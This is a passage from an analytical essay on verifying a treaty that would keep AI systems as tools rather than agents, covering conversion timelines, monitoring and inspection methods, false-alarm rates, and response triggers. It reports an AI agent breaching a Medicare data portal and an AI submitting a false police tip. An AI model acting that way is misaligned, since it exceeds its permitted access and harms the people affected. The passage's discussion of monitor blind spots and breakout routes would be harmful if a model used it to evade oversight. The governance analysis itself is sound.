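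The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a question included them. This weakness could matter more for agents, because a scaffold supplies instructions and information at every step. O'Brien and colleagues found that a different safeguard helped stop models from using supplied facts, but none of their defences withstood supplied facts combined with further training.

Agency would also be harder to filter out than virology. Developers could remove recorded agent sessions fairly easily, but models also learn about planning from ordinary text, much of which describes people pursuing goals. Removing all of that text would leave little to train on. A milder filter would probably leave the model able to act, but less practised at it. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge, so it can't show how much time filtering out agency would add.

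The scientists' warning about denaturing applies here too. A laboratory that already has plenty of chips and a stock of long-task environments could remove a barrier, perhaps in days or weeks. A laboratory without them would have to acquire them first. Filtering is therefore more useful alongside limits on components than in place of them.

### Erosion, public models and the needs of tool users

Fixed limits lose their effect as computing power grows. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps doubling every six months. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the outset, but only 5.74 months if it waited two years before cheating. With Gan's illustrative values, cooperation can last until month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance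 costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8.

A cap on total chips would slow this decline, but better training methods would continue it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that would take sixteen H100s two years now would take them nine days four years from now. If agent training improved equally fast, the 189-day conversion with a tenth of the chips would take 78 days after one year and 41 days after two. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

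One response is to keep tightening the limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests testing models on a broad range of abilities and revising the compute cap when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. A tool-only treaty could instead require a yearly repeat of the timed trial described earlier, and tighter limits whenever engineers converted the test model too quickly.

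Political opposition could prevent tighter limits even if they were technically easy to impose. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the head of the technical body could change some thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block a change that would slow its own breakout.

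Limits on private laboratories also cannot stop people from using public models whose weights they have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them openly released. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to be six to twelve months behind closed ones, and the forum post from September 2026 put the gap at six to eight months. Any party could therefore have a fairly strong agent within hours of abandoning a treaty.

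However, its rivals could download the same agent. If both sides can convert within hours, the head start is little more than the time the second side takes to notice. To gain a larger advantage, a party would have to improve the public agent or run many more copies of it, and limits on chips and environments would slow that work. Governments could also stop companies from releasing the weights of stronger models, which would keep public agents from getting much better. Public agents therefore rule out a world without agents, but limits could still delay a decisive lead.

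Critics could also object that useful tools need the same components as agents. This is largely true of chips, base models and short-task environments, where any limit strict enough to delay a breakout would also hurt ordinary users. It is less true of long practice, because a coding assistant that works for five minutes at a time benefits from four hours of practice but doesn't depend on it. However, customers would like assistants that work for longer, so companies would ask for exemptions. Each exemption would let another developer keep a model that could become an agent with only a change of settings.

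### From days to months

The table shows how conversion time might grow as a treaty added one limit after another. The figures are judgements based on the estimates above, and they leave out public agents, which would remain available within hours. The last two rows are especially uncertain.

| Limits in force | Fastest private route left | Time to an agent dependable over several hours |
|---|---|---|
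| A promise not to run agents | Restoring an old agent | Hours to 2 days |
| Also, destruction of old agents | Lifting limits on a practised model | 1 to 4 days |
| Also, no long practice in any tool model's training | Retraining in stockpiled environments | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Also, no private long-task environments | Rebuilding environments, then retraining | 1 to 4 months |
| Also, a tenth of the chips | The same work on fewer chips | 3 months to more than a year |

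Keeping practice on long tasks out of tool models lengthens conversion time the most, but it works only if laboratories have also destroyed their old agents and withdrawn every model that has already had such practice. Removing private long-task environments then adds weeks and burdens users fairly little. Deep cuts in chips could add months, but they would burden people who only want tools far more than any other limit.

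These estimates assume that skill at five-minute tasks doesn't carry over fully to tasks lasting hours. If it does, a laboratory could add a scaffold to a strong tool model and have a dependable agent within days, without long-task environments or much computing power. Only a weaker tool model would then add much delay, and it would lengthen the payoff time more than the conversion time. Negotiators would want the result of a timed trial before asking the public to give up better tools for a longer warning.

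## Detecting a conversion and responding in time

If a treaty lets laboratories keep the components of an agent, other governments have to check often how the laboratories use them. If a conversion took five days, a quarterly review that caught every violation could still come weeks too late.

### Signs of a conversion

Turning tools into agents would change a laboratory's daily work in ways that an inspector with access could see.

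| Sign | Ordinary work at a tool laboratory | During a conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | Frequent, on short tasks | Jobs that reward success on long tasks or imitate recorded agent work |
| Unattended runs | None above the legal limit, apart from safety tests | Many runs lasting hours |
| Internal computing | In line with research plans and customer demand | A jump in work that no customer ordered |
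| Permissions | Narrow, with a person approving actions | Models may use accounts, go online or start jobs by themselves |
| Staff | Engineers assigned to products | Engineers leave products at short notice |

The signs of a conversion depend on how it is done. Lifting the limits on a model already practised at agentic work requires no training, so an inspector would see only wider permissions and longer runs, perhaps minutes after the order. Retraining is easier to spot because it can keep hundreds of sandboxes busy for days, as it did for DeepSWE.

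Long unattended runs are probably the clearest sign of a conversion, because the tool-only commitment makes them rare. Training jobs are harder to judge, because a tool laboratory runs them every day and inspectors have to read the code and the tasks to find out what a job trains the model to do. But if the legal limit on unattended runs is five minutes, a four-hour run is 48 times the limit, whatever the laboratory intended. Safety tests are the main innocent explanation for long runs, and a laboratory could announce those in advance.

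### The six-layer scheme

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Three use equipment. Security features inside the chips could log their work, network devices could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors such as power meters could help show whether a data centre is doing what its owner declared. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Inspectors would check that each declaration is true and complete.

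The scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months supply about 2.9 million chip-hours, more than 300 times what DeepSWE's final training run used. Many conversions would therefore be too small for the scheme to cover. Baker and colleagues think the chip features and network devices might also work for small uses of a leading model. They doubt that the power sensors or the methods that rely on staff would work, because a small job can fall within a sensor's margin of error and needs few people.

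The speed of detection depends mostly on spending. Laboratories could submit declarations every few months or every few days, and Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the frequency. Checking every 3 days instead of every 90 would cost about 30 times as much. If a conversion began at a random moment, the average wait for the next check would fall from 45 days to a day and a half.

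The equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round it until researchers solve a long list of problems, and some existing chips might need replacing. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews much sooner. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4), but they would have little time to come forward if a conversion took a few days.

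### Methods from a catalogue of 28

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later survey, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research. Eight look for secret projects, twelve apply to laboratories that have declared themselves, five examine how chips are used, and three try to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The survey covers research that may take months or years, so some of its methods would be far too slow for a conversion. The times below are judgements.

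| Method | Likely time to an alarm | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring of what models are doing | Minutes to hours | May misread the work, and covers only known chips | Companies already do it, but can't yet prove to outsiders that it covers everything |
| AI review of all code | Hours to a day | Inspectors must know that every change went through it | Partly ready |
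| Resident auditors | A day or more | See only what they think to examine | Ready |
| Whistleblowers | Hours, or never | Depend on one person's courage | Ready |
| Short-notice inspections | Days | Need a suspicion to start from | Legal precedent exists |
| Signed statements from staff | Weeks to months | People can lie | Ready |
| Tests for unexplained gains in ability | Weeks to months | Nobody can predict ability accurately | Partly ready |

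Several of these methods have long histories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so nobody knows how quickly it would work in a crisis.

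Advance registration is slow, but it makes the fast methods more accurate. Scher points out that if laboratories register their plans, a violation can come only from a mistake by the authorities or from someone evading the process. An unannounced four-hour run at a tool laboratory would therefore be a breach even if it turned out to be a safety test.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. They would matter more in a sneak-out than in an open breakout, which uses chips that inspectors already know about. In a sneak-out, inspectors cannot install monitoring devices in a building they have never found.

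### Inspectors inside the laboratory

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. A week later, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argued that governments could verify a slowdown without any new technology.

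Choussat and Khoja propose whole-lab inspection, which would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computing use, but they could not change anything. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment, so Choussat and Khoja think that providing access would mostly mean granting read-only permissions. Inspectors could also have AI agents search the records, though a tool-only treaty would presumably need an exemption for that.

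The scheme suits a tool-only commitment well. Choussat and Khoja want inspectors to limit how long agents work alone, track how much computing power goes to internal use, and stop AI systems from starting training runs or approving their own release. These rules cover several of the signs in the first table. An inspector with live access to the job logs could notice a four-hour run on the day it happened, so whole-lab inspection could plausibly reduce detection time to a day or less.

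Choussat and Khoja are very confident about this, and compare an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. But no government has tried the scheme on an AI company. Logs are also useful only if someone reads the right ones in time, and the companies' own record in 2026 gives some reason for doubt.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

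These delays combine the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it took to tell anyone. On-site inspectors would remove most of the delay in telling, but not necessarily the delay in noticing. In the earlier example of a 5-day conversion and a 30-day payoff, agents produced the advantage on day 35. If outsiders took 60 days to learn of the conversion, even a 14-day response would come on day 74, 39 days too late.

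### Daley's objections

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to help enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but seismologists did not choose either number. The two countries never agreed on one, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley uses this history to show that governments decide politically how much uncertainty to accept.

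Daley expects AI inspections to cause a similar dispute, because access that reassures one country exposes another's secrets. Inspectors checking a data centre might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do work for its military. This is especially awkward for a tool-only treaty, because an inspector who confirms that a rival isn't converting may also learn how fast it could, and so how large a head start the inspector's own country would gain by converting first.

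Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already leaking. Staff move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign states can bribe insiders or break into the networks. This is a good answer for training methods, but it is less convincing for military work or customers' private data on the same machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that isn't ready. A government that wants fast detection now would therefore probably have to accept more exposure than one that can wait for better equipment.

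Better monitoring technology doesn't fully solve the problem because, according to Daley, it also makes spying easier. Even brief compliance reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images and hiring records. A rival can also store the reports and analyse them later with stronger AI. Fear of such spying makes governments restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty then cite that doubt to demand more access.

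Daley would slow this cycle by letting the inspected party verify what the monitors collect, keep and pass on. Run length suits this approach because a sealed device could report once a day whether any unregistered run had exceeded five minutes, which would reveal far less than the full logs. Both sides would still have to trust the device, and no one has shown that it would withstand tampering by a government.

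Because detection comes too late once a developer has copied its model, Daley also wants checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious results, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach. Checks during training would help against a laboratory that has to retrain its tool model, but not against one that has a practised model, which exists before the conversion starts and needs only a change of settings. In that case, governments can at best interrupt the agents before they achieve much.

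### Reading intent before the order

Inspectors would have more time if they knew beforehand which laboratories to watch most closely. Nuclear analysts have developed two methods for judging a programme's purpose from what it does openly. Carlson's *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency* lists nine signs that a civilian programme may really be for weapons. Any one is a warning, and a combination is grounds for serious concern. The table's second column below applies them to AI.

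| Carlson's sign | Possible equivalent at a tool laboratory |
|---|---|
| Enrichment or reprocessing out of scale with the country's nuclear power | Long-task work out of scale with the laboratory's products |
| Stockpiles beyond civilian needs | Environments, session records or chips beyond any stated use |
| Illicit purchases | Smuggled chips or stolen weights |
| Unusual facilities or operations | Sandboxes that stay open for hours when the product runs for minutes |
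| Trouble with inspectors | Missing logs or refused interviews |
| Apparent work on weapon design | A conversion plan or rehearsal |
| Missiles that could carry a warhead | Accounts and network access ready for agents to use |
| A tense region or other strategic motive | A government that fears a rival is about to convert |
| Military involvement in a civilian programme | Military staff helping to run a commercial laboratory |

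The other method, called the five Cs, extends the IAEA's checks of whether a country's declarations are correct and complete. Levite and Dalton add the two questions described earlier, about stated purpose (compatibility) and known routes to a weapon (cohesion). They also add consistency, which means checking whether the programme has the usual features of a peaceful one, such as normal safety practices.

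Northgate, an invented company, has a coding assistant with a five-minute limit. It has declared 3,000 four-hour environments for safety tests, but each test uses only 300. It keeps a fifth of its chips idle in case demand grows, though demand has been flat for two years. Forty engineers maintain its software for long training runs. It has released four models under the treaty and tested one of them, and inspectors have confirmed all these figures.

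- **Correctness:** Northgate passes, because its declarations are true.
- **Completeness:** It passes as far as inspectors can tell, since they have found nothing undeclared.
- **Compatibility:** It fails, because it has ten times as many environments as a test uses.
- **Cohesion:** The environments, idle chips and engineers together are most of what it would need to retrain its model as an agent.
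- **Consistency:** It fails, because a company that took safety testing seriously would have tested all four models.

Northgate also shows at least two of Carlson's signs, an oversized programme and a stockpile. Inspectors who checked only its declarations would have approved it. The evidence is not proof, because Northgate may have bought the environments in bulk, ordered the chips before demand levelled off, and kept on engineers who had built agents before the treaty. Inspectors could ask it to give up the 2,700 surplus environments. They would probably learn more about its intentions from its answer than they had from the count.

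Both methods would be harder to use for AI than for nuclear energy. Carlson can cite the industry's view that an enrichment plant is economic only if it supplies at least 20 reactors, but nobody has a comparable figure for how many training environments a company needs. Every leading laboratory has also already built agents, so each would show several warning signs on a treaty's first day. The tests would become more informative later, as inspectors saw which laboratories gave up their surplus and which added to it.

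Even a correct judgement about Northgate's intentions would not tell inspectors when it would act. They would still depend on alarms.

### Why most alarms would be false

Conversions would be rare, so even an accurate monitoring system would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a treaty covers 20 laboratories and a monitoring system checks each one every day, making 7,300 checks a year. On average, one of them begins a conversion every ten years. The system has a 95% chance of catching a conversion on its first day, and it raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks made when no conversion is under way.

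The system would then catch about one conversion every ten and a half years and raise 73 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in 770 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, it could raise only one false alarm in about 77,000 checks.

Further checks would improve the odds but take time. Suppose inspectors spend a day on site after each alarm, which confirms 95% of real conversions and clears 99% of false alarms. If they are still suspicious, they spend another day on interviews and code, which confirms 90% of the remaining real cases and clears 95% of the remaining false ones.

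| Checks completed | Day | Conversions caught per year | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring | 1 | 0.095 | 73 | 0.13% |
| Also, a visit to the site | 2 | 0.090 | 0.73 | 11% |
| Also, interviews and code | 3 | 0.081 | 0.037 | 69% |

After three days, governments would have an alarm that was more likely real than not. They would also have wrongly cleared or missed almost one conversion in five, and a five-day conversion would be more than half finished. Nobody has measured these error rates, and the calculation treats each check's errors as independent. But the monitoring system and the inspectors might both mistake the same odd but innocent safety test for a conversion.

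Checking less often would not help much. Weekly checks at the same error rate would produce about ten false alarms a year, but a laboratory could complete a five-day conversion between checks.

Governments should therefore match their response to the odds. Bombing a data centre on a 0.13% chance would be reckless. A one-day pause in the laboratory's training and long runs would be much easier to justify. If every false alarm led to such a pause, the 20 laboratories would lose 73 of their 7,300 laboratory-days (1%). Customers could keep using the tools throughout.

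### Responding within days

Quick detection achieves little if governments then spend weeks deciding what to do. Carlson gives the example of Iran, which had spoken of building a uranium enrichment plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year. Such a plant could have produced the material for a bomb in as little as two days. Even if inspectors noticed at once, international deliberations could easily take longer. Governments might also waste time on legal arguments, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid making highly enriched uranium.

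Levite and Dalton find that governments facing a threshold state tend to procrastinate, hoping for better information or that the crisis will come after they leave office. Israel held off for years after Iran passed the enrichment level that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had named as a red line in 2012. A government might need only a small part of that time to break out with AI agents.

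Parties could avoid some of the delay by agreeing on triggers in advance. These might include an unregistered run above the legal limit, a model receiving permission to start training jobs, internal computing far above the declared level, or a refusal to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, so a country could not avoid a trigger by keeping inspectors out.

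Baker and colleagues also suggest how to respond to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site, demand more intrusive access, and in extreme cases require the country to switch off its chips during the investigation. For a conversion that takes days, a brief pause would have to come before the questions.

A pause works against an unwilling government only if that government cannot override it. In one family of designs, a chip needs a digital licence that expires regularly and that other parties help to renew. If licences lasted a day and a five-day conversion were detected on day 1, the chips would stop by day 2 unless the parties agreed to renew the licences. Such locks also concentrate power, and Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve their use. An automatic one-day pause, with joint approval for anything longer,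 might reconcile that safeguard with the need for speed.

Reliable locks of this kind do not exist yet. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that parties could not switch off each other's chips, in which case a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Whole-lab inspection could not stop a breakout either, because a government could expel the inspectors and keep the chips running. The expulsion would immediately alert the other parties, but stopping the agents would require sanctions or sabotage.

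Planning would still help. In the earlier example with the 30-day payoff, cutting the response time from 60 days to 14 defeated the breakout, though it didn't prevent the conversion.

### Notice of withdrawal

A party could also leave the treaty legally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires 90 days' notice, and a party that honours such a notice period stays bound by the treaty until the period ends. Even though a laboratory can convert in five days, its rivals would have 90 days to prepare before the conversion starts, so a response that takes 60 days would be in place a month early.

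The notice period should therefore depend mainly on how long rivals need to respond. Conversion time matters more if the party gives no notice, or starts converting the day after giving it. A party that does either is breaking out, and a longer notice period would not slow it down.

Proposals for AI treaties differ on how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than the notice period in most of 86 existing international agreements, because signatories might need to leave quickly if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice, and a departing country would have to help the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving.

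A tool-only treaty could hardly offer such a certificate, because the departing country would still have most of what it needs and could not prove that it had deleted its models. Other parties also cannot always rely on the legal status of a withdrawal. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

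A tool-only treaty could instead make notice of withdrawal one of the agreed triggers. From the day a party gave notice, inspectors would check its laboratories daily, and the party would hand its long-task environments to a joint authority until the notice period ended. It would get them back if it left, so it would lose only the chance to prepare during the notice period. If the party refused these terms, the others could begin their response that day without waiting for the notice to expire.
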